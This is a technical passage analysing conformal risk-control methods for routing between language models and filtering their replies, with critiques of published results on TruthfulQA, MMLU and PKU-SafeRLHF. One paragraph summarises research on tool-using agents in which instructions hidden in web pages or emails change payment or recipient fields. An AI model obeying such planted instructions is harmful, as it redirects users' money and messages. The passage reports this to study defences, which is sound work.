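A counterexample from Joshi and colleagues shows why a bound on average risk isn't enough. In its simplest form, each case has a score drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 if the score is above λ. Then R(λ) = 1 − λ, and the ideal threshold is 1 − α. (Their paper gives it as α, which doesn't match its definition of the loss.) Suppose a procedure picks 1 − α + c or 1 − α − c by coin toss. With α = 0.10 and c = 0.05, the risk is 5% half the time and 15% the other half, so it averages exactly 10%, but the threshold is always off by 0.05, however much data there is.

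The effect on utility depends on the shape of the utility curve. If U(λ) = 1 − λ, the gains and losses cancel, so the coin-tossing procedure does as well on average as the ideal threshold. If U(λ) = 1 − λ², the two outcomes have utilities of 0.0975 and 0.2775, which average 0.1875. The ideal threshold gives 0.19, so the shortfall is 0.0025, or c².

CRC doesn't toss coins, and its threshold does settle down as data accumulate. When the slope of R stays away from zero, the typical error c shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a shortfall of c² shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This is how the claimed rate can be right even though the proof is wrong. To see what it needs, write utility as a function h of the true risk r. For a smooth curve,

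h(α) − average of h(r) ≈ h′(α) × (α − average r) − ½ × h″(α) × average of (r − α)².

The first term depends on the unused budget, which is at most 2B/(n + 1) on average. The second depends on the variance of the risk between calibration samples, which also shrinks like 1/n. Both terms are O(1/n) if the slope of R stays away from zero and the slopes of R and U change gradually. The theorem's Lipschitz condition doesn't guarantee gradual slopes, because it allows kinks.

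The theorem as stated fails when utility has a kink at the budget. With the same evenly spread scores and a 10% budget, suppose utility falls by three points for each percentage point of risk below the budget and rises by only one for each point above it. This satisfies every assumption of the theorem. With 500 calibration cases, the true risk has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, and the average shortfall is about 1.1 points of utility. With 50,000 cases, the shortfall is about 0.11 points, so a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of ten rather than a hundred.

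Joshi and colleagues prove a slower rate for their method, which uses one or more thresholds to filter a model's output. With one constraint, the shortfall is at most of order √(log n / n) if scores are reasonably common throughout their range. The rate is slower if the risk curve can get flatter, and for a curve as flat as the cubic example, the square root becomes a sixth root.

A language model asked for its confidence tends to give rounded figures like 0.8 or 0.05, so R falls in steps, although the theorem assumes it is continuous. The steps help, because Joshi and colleagues show that when scores take only finitely many values and the budget doesn't coincide with one of the steps, the shortfall they analyze shrinks almost exponentially fast. With enough data, the procedure nearly always picks the right step. Overman and Bayati search for λ on a grid, in steps of 0.01 for TruthfulQA,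 so similar reasoning should apply to their method.

A kink exactly at the budget would be a coincidence. With a few hundred calibration cases, the constants probably matter more than the rate. The risk bound does not depend on the utility theorem, because it follows from CRC's main result, which makes no assumptions about utility. If the theorem fails, the system may call the Guardian more often than it should, but the expected loss is still at most α.

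### Chow's reject option

Overman and Bayati describe their rule as a relative of the reject option, in which a classifier may decline to answer. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for declining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it for general losses. If declining carries a fixed loss, the classifier should decline whenever the expected loss from answering is higher. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0.3 for declining, the classifier should answer when its best label has more than a 70% chance of being right.

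Chow's rule and Conformal Arbitrage are more alike than they seem, although the first starts from a fixed penalty for not answering and the second from a limit on risk. Franc and colleagues prove that two versions of the problem with such limits have solutions of the same form as Chow's rule. One version answers as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among the answers below a limit. The other minimises that error rate while answering at least a given share of cases. Both lead to a threshold on the expected loss, with random choices needed only for cases exactly at the threshold.

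A more important difference is what the threshold applies to. For 0/1 errors, Chow's rule uses the probability of the best answer, and Conformal Arbitrage uses its lead over the runner-up. With two options whose probabilities add up to 1, the rules are equivalent, since a top score of 0.7 means a gap of 0.4. With four options they can disagree:

| Primary's scores | Top score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
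| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If these scores are true probabilities, the Primary's top-scoring answer is wrong 50% of the time on the first question and 60% on the second. Chow's rule would therefore decline the second question before the first. Conformal Arbitrage with λ = 0.1 instead defers the first question to the Guardian and lets the Primary answer the second. This makes some sense if the Guardian may choose only among the candidates, because two candidates include the right answer 95% of the time on the first question, while all four are needed to match that on the second.

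Chow's rule assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. If they are, the developer can work out the error rate without any labels, from how often the rule declines to answer. For example, if a slightly stricter threshold declines another 2% of cases, each with about a 30% chance of error, the share of all cases answered wrongly falls by about 0.6 percentage points. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

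A language model's stated confidence contains errors. Conformal Arbitrage keeps the expected loss within the budget despite these errors, because it measures the loss on scored cases instead of inferring it from the Primary's confidence. However, the errors can still cause it to send the wrong requests to the Guardian.

Even perfect Primary scores wouldn't fully solve that problem. Declining costs the same every time in Chow's model, but a Guardian is more useful on some requests than on others. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for passing a question from a cheap model to an expensive one. If calling the second model has a cost c, the system should defer when

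P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c.

Suppose c is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. On an obscure legal question, the first model has a 40% chance of being right and the second 45%. The gain of 5 points is less than c, so the system should not defer to the second model. On a mathematics question, the chances are 60% and 95%, so the gain of 35 points exceeds c and the system should defer. A rule based only on the first model's confidence would defer the legal question before the mathematics question.

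Confidence alone is enough when it ranks questions in the same order as the difference between the two models' chances of being right. This happens, for instance, when the second model is equally likely to be right on every question. Jitkrittum and colleagues find that using confidence alone can do much worse when the second model is a specialist, when many labels are wrong, or when the data have changed since training. Conformal Arbitrage has the same weakness because, although its calibration accounts for the Guardian's overall performance, it uses only the Primary's scores to choose which requests to send to the Guardian.

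Jitkrittum and colleagues improve on using confidence in these settings by training a small additional model to predict how much the second model would help. A developer could also use CRC to calibrate a threshold on that prediction. The loss would be the Primary's shortfall when it acts and zero when the system defers to a Guardian with the full list, so deferring more often would still never increase the loss.

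### Random routing

The simplest alternative is to choose between the models at random. On TruthfulQA, Overman and Bayati compare their method with a random router that has the same average cost. The router's expected accuracy is the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted by the share of questions sent to each. GPT-4.1 nano scores 55.9% and GPT-4.1 scores 83.3%, so sending half the questions to each would give an expected accuracy of 69.6%.

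The score gap does better if it picks out questions on which the Guardian helps more than usual. Suppose half the questions have small gaps, and the models perform as follows:

| Questions | Primary correct | Guardian correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 40% | 80% |
| Large gap | 72% | 86% |
| All | 56% | 83% |

Sending a random half of the questions to the Guardian gives 69.5%. Sending it the small-gap half instead, and leaving the rest to the Primary, gives (80% + 72%) / 2, or 76%, with the same number of Guardian calls. If the gap were unrelated to where the Guardian helps, both halves of the table would look like the bottom row and this advantage would disappear.

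The efficiency of Conformal Arbitrage seems to come from the score gap rather than from statistical calibration, which Overman and Bayati credit for it. A developer could also calibrate the random router with CRC, using the random number drawn for each request as its score. The router would have the same guarantee, because its loss never rises with λ either, but it would need more Guardian calls to stay within the budget.

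### Why access to the scores is enough

Conformal Arbitrage treats both models as black boxes that return numbers. It doesn't change their parameters or need the probabilities they assign to each word, which many commercial services don't reveal. In the TruthfulQA experiment, the prompt tells the model to rate each answer from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 1 (certainly correct) and to avoid similar scores unless it can't decide between the answers. The software then divides each score by the total so that they add up to 1. A person can also be the Guardian, but must score every option for every calibration case.

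The guarantee holds even if these numbers aren't accurate probabilities, as long as the developer obtains them in the same way during calibration and in use. For example, if a model's reply isn't a readable list, the software gives all the answers equal scores. The gap is then zero, every answer becomes a candidate, and the Guardian decides. The guarantee also allows randomness in the models' replies, as long as it works the same way for calibration requests and new ones.

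Small choices in this processing still affect which requests go to the Guardian. Dividing by the total turns scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 into 0.50, 0.39 and 0.11, so the gap between the top two shrinks from 0.20 to 0.11. Scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.50, and the Primary appears to strongly favor the first answer even though it gave all three low scores. Rescaling doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but a λ calibrated on rescaled scores can't be applied to raw ones.

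### Free-text replies

The method needs a finite list of actions, because it measures the gap between the Primary's top choice and its runner-up, and the Guardian must find the action it scores highest in the full list. When a chatbot writes a reply, the possible actions are all the texts it could have written. There are too many to score, and the Primary normally produces only one. Overman and Bayati tested the method only on fixed choices, and they note that free text would need loss functions designed for it.

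One way around this is to have the Primary write five drafts, which both models could then score like answers to a multiple-choice question. The guarantee would cover new requests as long as the system generated the drafts the same way each time. But the loss would be measured against the best of the five, so if the Guardian gave every draft a safety score of 0.1, the loss would be zero whichever one the user received.

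Adding a standard refusal to every list fixes this. If the Guardian always gives the refusal a safety score of 1, the highest score in the list is always 1, and the loss becomes 1 minus the safety score of the delivered reply. The budget then limits how unsafe the replies are by the Guardian's scores, rather than only how far they fall short of the best draft. A Primary that scores only helpfulness will put the refusal near the bottom, so the Guardian can choose it only if λ is large enough to make it a candidate. This will probably require a larger λ, which applies to harmless requests as well as risky ones.

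The other way is to change the loss. Suppose the Primary writes one reply with a confidence score, and the Guardian writes its own reply if that score is too low. Using the harm in whatever the user receives as the loss can break CRC's condition, because on some requests the Guardian's reply will be more harmful, and deferring more readily would then raise the loss. A safer choice is to count a loss only when the Primary acts, equal to how much more harmful its reply is than the Guardian's would have been, or zero if it is no more harmful. That loss never rises as the system defers more, but measuring it requires replies from both models to every calibration request and a judge to score them. It again limits harm only relative to the Guardian.

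## What the Conformal Arbitrage experiments found

Overman and Bayati tested Conformal Arbitrage on three datasets in which the system picks from fixed choices. They measured the trade-off between cost and accuracy on TruthfulQA and MMLU, and between helpfulness and harm on PKU-SafeRLHF. In each test, they randomly split the examples into a calibration set and a test set, chose λ on the calibration set, measured results on the test set, and repeated this 30 times. For most budgets, the system beat a random mix of the same two models, usually by one to four percentage points.

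### TruthfulQA

GPT-4.1 nano was the Primary and GPT-4.1 the Guardian. Each trial used 400 of the 684 questions for calibration and the other 284 for testing. The budget α is the accuracy the system may lose relative to GPT-4.1 alone. In the table, ± marks the standard deviation between trials, and the last column compares the system's accuracy with that of a random router that costs the same.

| System | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Guardian calls | Gain over random, in points |
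|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano alone | 55.9% ± 1.5 | $0.032 | 0% | |
| α = 0.25 | 62.1% ± 2.5 | $0.188 | 27.7% | −1.1 |
| α = 0.20 | 67.2% ± 2.5 | $0.234 | 34.3% | +1.9 |
| α = 0.15 | 71.4% ± 2.4 | $0.302 | 44.9% | +2.9 |
| α = 0.10 | 76.6% ± 1.7 | $0.407 | 62.1% | +3.1 |
| α = 0.05 | 80.6% ± 1.7 | $0.521 | 78.9% | +1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 83.3% ± 1.1 | $0.620 | 100% | |

At α = 0.10, the system was about a third cheaper than GPT-4.1 and 6.7 points less accurate. A random router would have cost about 48 cents per thousand questions at the same accuracy, so routing by the score gap saved roughly 15%.

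The 6.7-point drop is well below the permitted 10 points, partly because the loss counts only questions that GPT-4.1 gets right. Nano also correctly answers some questions that GPT-4.1 gets wrong, which offsets part of the lost accuracy.

The gains are small compared with the variation between trials. At α = 0.10 the average gain is only 3.1 points, and a developer who calibrates once could easily end up two points above or below the average. The trials also reshuffle the same 684 questions, so averaging over them can't remove the uncertainty that comes from which questions are in the set. The standard error from this source is roughly one point for each gain. The gains of around three points are therefore probably real, while the 1.6-point gain at α = 0.05 is less certain.

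The costs are partly estimates. When nano passes two of the four answers to the Guardian, the cost formula counts 75% of the full prompt. Overman and Bayati call this conservative, but the fixed instructions in their prompt are longer than a typical question with its answers, so removing two answers would save less than a quarter of the prompt. Even charging full price for every Guardian call would raise the cost at α = 0.10 by only about one cent and lower the gains over random routing by at most 0.7 points.

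### MMLU

MMLU is a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each trial drew 1,000 questions, balanced across subjects, and used half for calibration and half for testing. The experiment used the same two models as before.

| System | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Guardian calls | Gain over random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano alone | 59.1% ± 1.1 | $0.035 | 0% | |
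| α = 0.25 | 61.8% ± 1.9 | $0.111 | 13.0% | −0.5 |
| α = 0.20 | 66.3% ± 2.1 | $0.194 | 24.5% | +1.1 |
| α = 0.15 | 70.6% ± 2.2 | $0.317 | 42.9% | +0.8 |
| α = 0.10 | 75.3% ± 2.0 | $0.416 | 55.8% | +1.8 |
| α = 0.05 | 80.2% ± 2.6 | $0.624 | 86.9% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 82.8% ± 0.8 | $0.676 | 100% | |

The gains are smaller than on TruthfulQA, but the estimates are more reliable because the 30 trials covered thousands of different questions. The standard error of each gain is probably under half a point. If so, the 1.8-point gain at α = 0.10 is real, while the results at the smallest and largest budgets are hard to distinguish from no gain. At α = 0.05, the system called GPT-4.1 on most questions and cost 92% as much as using it for every question.

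Overman and Bayati suggest that the gains shrank because difficulty varies more across MMLU's subjects than within TruthfulQA. They did not test this, and it isn't obvious why more variation would shrink the gains. A mix of easy and hard questions should help a router if the Primary's confidence tracks difficulty. Nano's confidence may track difficulty less closely on MMLU.

### Calibration size and raw scores

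Overman and Bayati repeated the TruthfulQA test with 300 and 500 calibration questions. At α = 0.10, accuracy was 75.7% with 300, 76.6% with 400 and 76.5% with 500, and the gain over random routing stayed between 2.8 and 3.2 points. More data mainly made the threshold λ steadier, as its standard deviation between trials fell from 0.048 with 300 questions to 0.026 with 500. The accuracy figures did not become steadier, but calibrating on 500 questions left at most 184 for testing.

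A second variation replaced the Guardian's 0/1 scores with GPT-4.1's own confidence scores. Accuracy rose by about half a point at the two tightest budgets and fell by 1.1 and 2.3 points at the two loosest. The paper calls the cost differences negligible, but its figures range from 13% cheaper at α = 0.25 to 6% more expensive at α = 0.05. Most of the change in accuracy therefore comes from calling the Guardian more or less often, and the gains over random routing changed by a point or less. With confidence scores, α also limits lost confidence points instead of lost accuracy, and few users would know how to set that limit.

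### Letting the Guardian see every answer

The most informative variation let GPT-4.1 choose from all four answers whenever nano deferred, instead of only from nano's candidates. The thresholds were the same, so GPT-4.1 handled the same questions.

| Budget | Accuracy, candidates only | Accuracy, all answers | Gain over random, candidates only | Gain over random, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
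| α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 68.7% | −1.1 | +4.6 |
| α = 0.20 | 67.2% | 71.3% | +1.9 | +5.2 |
| α = 0.15 | 71.4% | 74.1% | +2.9 | +5.0 |
| α = 0.10 | 76.6% | 78.5% | +3.1 | +4.3 |
| α = 0.05 | 80.6% | 81.2% | +1.6 | +2.0 |

This explains why the standard version did worse than random routing at α = 0.25. At that budget the candidate set had only 1.46 answers on average, so nano had often discarded the right answer before the question reached GPT-4.1. Showing GPT-4.1 every answer cost between 1% and 10% more.

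The score gap finds the questions where the larger model helps most, though nano still gets many questions wrong that GPT-4.1 would have got right. At α = 0.20, GPT-4.1 handled 34.3% of the questions and raised accuracy by 15.4 points over nano alone. It must therefore have been about 45 points more accurate than nano on those questions, compared with 27 points over the whole test and 18 on the questions left to nano.

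With only four answers, there is little reason to hide any of them from the Guardian.

### A stronger Primary

Overman and Bayati also replaced nano with GPT-4.1 mini, a mid-sized model. Mini alone answered 77.4% of questions correctly, at 12.6 cents per thousand. Mini and GPT-4.1 together reached 81.6% for 26.5 cents with a budget of 0.05, and 83.5% for 37.5 cents with a budget of 0.025. These accuracies were 2.1 and 2.6 points higher than with random routing, and the second was about the same as GPT-4.1's. The paper describes the 83.5% result as matching GPT-4.1 for 40% of the cost, but the cost in its table is 61%, so 40% is roughly the saving.

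These numbers weaken the main TruthfulQA result. Mini without a router was slightly more accurate than the pair of nano and GPT-4.1 at α = 0.10, and it cost less than a third as much. At α = 0.05, the pair with mini was more accurate than the pair with nano and cost half as much. A developer using nano could have gained about three points over random routing by carefully tuning the threshold, but would have benefited far more from trying the mid-sized model.

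### Helpfulness against harm

The PKU-SafeRLHF test used the 3,552 conflict cases, each a request with two replies. GPT-4.1, now the Primary, scored how helpful each reply was, with instructions to ignore safety and never give equal scores. The Guardian was a rule rather than a model, and it picked the reply with the lower severity label in the dataset. Each trial drew 500 cases for calibration and 500 for testing.

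Agreement is the share of cases where the system picked the reply that annotators labelled more helpful. Severity loss is how much more severe the chosen reply was, on average, than the safer one, measured on the scale from 0 to 3. The random router in the last column has the same severity loss as the system.

| System | Agreement | Severity loss | Guardian calls | Gain over random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
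| Primary alone | 51.9% ± 1.9 | 0.676 ± 0.033 | 0% | |
| α = 0.60 | 47.5% ± 2.9 | 0.571 ± 0.070 | 19.0% | +1.2 |
| α = 0.50 | 44.3% ± 2.6 | 0.482 ± 0.053 | 35.6% | +2.8 |
| α = 0.40 | 39.3% ± 3.4 | 0.379 ± 0.064 | 51.8% | +3.3 |
| α = 0.30 | 32.5% ± 2.6 | 0.245 ± 0.043 | 71.7% | +3.7 |
| α = 0.20 | 27.0% ± 1.8 | 0.161 ± 0.021 | 82.2% | +2.8 |
| α = 0.10 | 21.4% ± 1.6 | 0.080 ± 0.022 | 91.8% | +1.5 |
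| Guardian alone | 15.6% ± 1.1 | 0 | 100% | |

At α = 0.30, the system removed almost two thirds of the severity loss and kept 63% of the agreement. Compared with always following the Guardian, the Primary alone gains 5.4 points of agreement for every 0.1 of severity loss, while the system at α = 0.30 gains 6.9 points, which is better but not dramatically so. The paper says that at α = 0.10 the system more than doubles the Guardian's helpfulness, but the system's 21.4% is only 1.4 times the Guardian's 15.6%.

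Average severity loss stayed under budget in every row, as CRC guarantees, but individual trials often went over. If the losses at α = 0.40 were roughly normally distributed, more than a third of the trials exceeded 0.40.

The cases that the Primary decided alone were riskier than average. At α = 0.30 it decided 28.3% of cases, and these account for all of the 0.245 average severity loss, since the Guardian's choices add none. The loss in these cases averaged 0.87, compared with 0.68 when the Primary decides every case. A wide gap in helpfulness probably often means that one reply gives working instructions and the other doesn't. The router lets such replies through because they are clearly helpful, and the budget limits only how many get through.

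A deployed system would have no severity labels, so it would need a classifier or a person as Guardian, and their mistakes would add harm not counted in the table. With a person as Guardian, α = 0.30 would mean human review of seven in ten requests, though this share should be lower in ordinary traffic, where sharp conflicts are rare.

### Labels that disagree

The Primary is supposed to represent the helpful end of this frontier, but it picked the reply labelled more helpful only 51.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 may have favoured safer replies despite its instructions, or the helpfulness labels may be unreliable in these unusual cases. Overman and Bayati do not investigate the cause. A Primary that followed the labels would start near 100%, and the trade-off might then look quite different.

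The Guardian's 15.6% agreement with the helpful label is even stranger, because the filter was meant to keep only cases in which the more helpful reply was the less safe one. A rule that always picks the safer reply should never match the helpful label in those cases. The likely explanation is that the filter used the annotators' choice of the safer reply, the Guardian used the severity levels, and the two sometimes conflict. If so, the more helpful reply also had the lower severity level in about 550 of the 3,552 cases, and by that measure those cases involved no trade-off. They matter most when the risk limit is tight. At α = 0.10, always picking the reply with the lower severity level would have produced nearly three quarters of the system's 21.4% agreement.

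The definition of the loss is also inconsistent. The text gives the Guardian's score as 1 for the less severe reply and 0 for the other, so the loss is either 0 or 1, but the results use a scale from 0 to 3. Choosing the more severe reply always adds at least 1 to the severity loss, so the severity loss is never smaller than the 0/1 loss. If calibration had used the 0/1 loss and brought it close to α, as CRC normally does, the severity loss would have been close to α or above it. It was clearly below α in every row, so calibration probably used the severity scale. In that case, the maximum loss B in the CRC formula should have been 3 instead of the stated 1. With 500 cases, this changes the left side of the formula by only 0.004, too little to affect the results.

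### The missing comparison with weights

None of the baselines combined the two objectives with a weight. The experiments didn't include a model trained on a weighted reward, a Safe RLHF model, or a rule that picked the reply with the highest weighted total, so they can't show that a calibrated threshold beats a trade-off weight.

In the PKU-SafeRLHF test, the last of these baselines would have tied. Suppose a system picks the reply with the higher total of

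helpfulness + c × Guardian score,

where the Guardian's score is 1 for the less severe reply and 0 for the other, as the text defines it. The more severe reply wins only if its lead in helpfulness is greater than c. Conformal Arbitrage delivers the more severe reply only if its lead is greater than λ. With two replies and a 0/1 Guardian, the two rules make the same choice in every case when c = λ. The threshold is a trade-off weight here, and calibration is a way to set it from a stated limit. The advantage of the router is that it consults the Guardian only on close decisions, whereas the weighted total needs a Guardian score every time.

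A random router is also a weak baseline. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that they did not compare their method with routers designed for cost and accuracy, and they don't claim to beat them. They also didn't run their own rule with hand-picked thresholds. Such thresholds would trace the same frontier, so that test would have separated the contribution of the score gap from that of calibration.

### Reuse and related tests in 2026

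OpenAI has released several newer generations of models since GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so the accuracies and prices above are out of date. The procedure still applies to newer models, but each pair needs its own threshold. The result with GPT-4.1 mini also suggests that the benefit of routing can vary a lot between pairs.

No direct replication seems to have appeared. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) comes closest. It presents a method for specialist models that keep learning after deployment, and compares it with Conformal Arbitrage as a baseline on three question sets.

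| Test and error limit | Conformal Arbitrage as they ran it: answered / wrong | Their own method: answered / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical exams, 20% | 28.4% / 8.0% | 39.4% / 11.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics, 5% | 9.0% / 0.3% | 71.7% / 2.6% |
| ARC, school science, 10% | 0% / none | 56.2% / 7.8% |

The second figure in each pair is the share of wrong answers among those the system gave. The Conformal Arbitrage baseline, whose results look bad, differs from the original method. Khosravi and Huo describe it as a fixed threshold from an exact binomial bound, equivalent to LTT, and they had it abstain when unsure. The original uses CRC, which is less cautious, and passes unsure cases to a Guardian that answers them. A system with no Guardian and a stricter margin will answer fewer questions. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about the original method, though they show that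 a threshold fixed in advance can be very conservative when the limit is tight.

Results from other routers are a more useful check. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) routes questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, between the small model Qwen3-4B and a model that uses more computation because it reasons at length before answering. At the same error rate, its router used 12% to 19% less computation than random mixing. By the same measure, Conformal Arbitrage at α = 0.10 saved about 15% on TruthfulQA and 12% on MMLU. The savings are similar in size, though the settings differ too much for a close comparison.

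Uddin and Bauer come closer to testing calibration itself. Their text-based router chose between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much. They limited the failure rate among questions sent to the cheaper model, testing limits from 5% to 50% on GSM8K and MMLU. The failure rate stayed within the limit as often as the guarantee requires when they used the calibrated threshold, but exceeded it on GSM8K when they used a threshold tuned on validation data without a safety margin. Across ten models, they found that how much a router can safely send to a cheaper model depends on both the model and the task.

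## Controlling several risks at once

A company may want to limit violent content, leaks of private data and unreliable answers, with a separate budget for each. If all three losses fall as one threshold rises, it can run CRC once for each loss and deploy the highest of the three thresholds. Bai and Ramdas extend their method of recovering unused budget to such cases. But the strictest limit then determines the threshold for all three risks. If the privacy limit requires a threshold of 0.8 and the other two require only 0.3, the system will withhold many replies that contain no private data.

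Putting all the risks under one shared limit is worse, because the average can hide a rare but serious failure. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied agents that use software tools to send emails or make payments. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email to change what the agent enters in one of a tool's fields. A changed sentence in the body of an email may do little harm, but a changed recipient or bank account can do a lot. Target fields, such as the recipient or bank account, made up about 12% of all fields in the tests. If every violation fell in these fields, a 1% limit across all fields would allow a violation rate of about 8% in them (1% / 0.12). In one test with an overall limit of 10%, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but the system let through every attacked target field.

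Giving the target fields their own threshold and a 1% budget kept their violation rate at or below 0.3% with all six language models, but the agents' measured utility was only 9% to 15%. Methods with a single threshold reached up to 43% utility, but none stayed within the 1% budget on every model. These figures come from a diagnostic score that compares each field with the attacker's text, which a deployed system would not have.

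Limiting one risk may not limit another. Farzaneh and Simeone used LTT to tune a wireless network with two classes of user. When they limited the average delay for only one class, the other class's delay exceeded its limit in 83% of runs. When they swapped the classes, the figure was 87%.

Separate thresholds avoid these problems but create many combinations to search. With 20 candidate values per threshold, there are 400 settings for two thresholds and 8,000 for three. LTT can test them all, but the Bonferroni correction becomes severe. With 6,480 settings, 500 cases, a 10% budget and δ = 0.10, a setting needs a p-value of about 0.000015 or less to pass. Hoeffding's bound gives a p-value of 0.000045 even to a setting with no errors, so no setting can pass. The exact binomial test allows up to 23 errors, compared with 40 when only one setting is tested.

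### Pareto Testing

The figure of 6,480 comes from *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), which combined 18, 20 and 18 values of three thresholds. The method uses half of the calibration data to choose which settings to test and the other half to test them.

1. The developer splits the calibration data into two parts.
2. On the first part, they measure every setting on all the objectives, both those with limits and those they only want to improve, such as cost. They keep only the settings on the Pareto front.
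3. For each of these settings and each limited risk, they calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that the risk is above its limit. The largest of these is the setting's combined p-value. They rank the settings from the smallest combined p-value to the largest.
4. On the second part of the data, they calculate the combined p-values afresh and test the settings in the order from step 3, each at the full δ. They stop at the first failure.
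5. From the settings that passed, they deploy the one that does best on the objectives without limits.

In this invented example, δ is 0.10 and the p-values come from the second half of the data.

| Setting, in test order | Safety p-value | Privacy p-value | Combined | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Pass | $9 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Pass | $7 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.14 | Fail | $6 |
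| D | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Not tested | $5 |

The developer deploys B. D is cheaper and would have passed, but testing had already stopped at C.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) prove that the method is valid. A setting is unsafe if at least one of its risks is above the limit. Its combined p-value can be u or less only if all its individual p-values are, including the one for a risk that is above its limit. That p-value is u or less with probability at most u, so the same is true of the combined p-value. The developer therefore needs no extra correction for the number of limits.

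The ranking that sets the testing order depends only on the first half of the data, and the final p-values depend only on the second. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the ranking can be treated as fixed before testing starts, so the usual argument for fixed-order testing applies. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes meets all the limits.

Splitting the data allows a higher observed error rate than the Bonferroni correction does. With 250 of the 500 cases left for testing, the exact binomial test allows 18 errors, a rate of 7.2%. Testing all 6,480 settings on the full 500 cases with the correction allows a rate of only 4.6%.

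Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried Pareto Testing on BERT, a small language model from 2018. They made the model faster by dropping words from the input, stopping before the last layer and removing some of its attention heads, with a threshold for each. They aimed to minimise computation while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit. Across five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by the other methods with a guarantee. Another test set two limits, one on average accuracy loss and one on the loss for the worst-affected class. The average limit determined the result when it was tight, but as they relaxed it, the limit for the worst-affected class became the deciding one.

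Later versions change which settings the method searches. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, search only the part of the front likely to pass, arguing that finding the whole front is wasteful. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a version that also uses prior expectations, such as that longer prompts are more reliable, to explore several branches of settings instead of one list. In a test with 100 prompts for classifying film reviews, it found shorter acceptable prompts than ordinary Pareto Testing did. Its guarantee is weaker, because it limits only the expected share of unsafe settings among those that pass. If a developer then picks the passing setting that uses the least compute, the chance that it is unsafe may be higher than that share.

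### How MultiRisk sets thresholds in order

Pareto Testing works for any kind of setting. MultiRisk, which Joshi and colleagues posted in December 2025, handles the narrower problem of a sequence of filters. It sets one threshold at a time, which avoids searching a grid.

Each reply gets several scores, such as unsafety and uncertainty, and the developer ranks the scores by priority. The system checks them in that order, and the first score above its threshold determines what the system does. For example, a high unsafety score could lead to a refusal, and a high uncertainty score to a warning at the top of the reply. If no score is above its threshold, the user gets the original reply. Unlike in the earlier examples, a higher threshold makes the system act less often.

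The loss for filter j is

L_j = V_j if S₁ ≤ λ₁, …, S_{j−1} ≤ λ_{j−1} and S_j > λ_j, and L_j = 0 otherwise.

For filter j, S_j is the score, λ_j is the threshold, and V_j is the cost to the provider of the filter's action. Each filter's average loss must stay within a budget α_j. Subject to these budgets, MultiRisk minimises the average cost of the replies that pass every filter. Lowering any threshold reduces that cost because fewer replies pass, so the best thresholds are the lowest the budgets allow.

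The simpler version, MultiRisk-Base, works directly from the calibration averages, with no safety margin. It lowers the safety threshold until the safety filter has used its budget, then keeps that threshold and does the same for the uncertainty filter.

The ordinary CRC rule is enough for the safety filter alone, but adding the uncertainty filter takes some care. The uncertainty filter's loss also depends on the safety threshold, since a higher safety threshold lets more replies through to the uncertainty filter. As with any CRC threshold, exchangeability doesn't apply directly to the safety threshold. MultiRisk handles this by calculating a second, slightly higher safety threshold, which it never deploys.

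For simplicity, suppose there are 99 calibration cases, each intervention has a loss of exactly 1, and the risk limits are 10% for refusals and 5% for warnings.

- The deployed safety threshold λ₁ may trigger at most nine refusals in the calibration data, since (9 + 1) / 100 is 10%.
- The auxiliary threshold λ₁′ uses a budget reduced by 1/100, so it may trigger at most eight.
- The uncertainty threshold λ₂ may trigger at most four warnings among the replies that pass λ₁′, since (4 + 1) / 100 is 5%.

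The system then runs with λ₁ and λ₂. The proof that warnings stay within their limit uses a hypothetical observer who sees the next case as well as the calibration cases. Let n be the number of calibration cases and V the largest possible loss from a refusal.

1. The observer finds the lowest safety threshold at which the average refusal loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α₁ − V/(n + 1). Call it Γ.
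2. With Γ in place, the observer finds the lowest uncertainty threshold at which the average warning loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α₂. Both thresholds treat all the cases alike, so exchangeability keeps the expected warning loss on the next case within α₂.
3. The deployed λ₁ is no higher than Γ. At Γ, the calibration losses plus one worst-case loss average at most α₁, so Γ meets the condition that defines λ₁, and λ₁ is the lowest threshold that does.
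4. The auxiliary λ₁′ is no lower than Γ, because it assumes the worst possible loss on the next case. It therefore sends at least as many replies to the uncertainty filter, and λ₂ ends up no lower than the observer's uncertainty threshold.
5. Compared with the observer's system, the real one sends no more replies to the uncertainty filter, and that filter acts no more readily. Its expected loss is therefore at most α₂.

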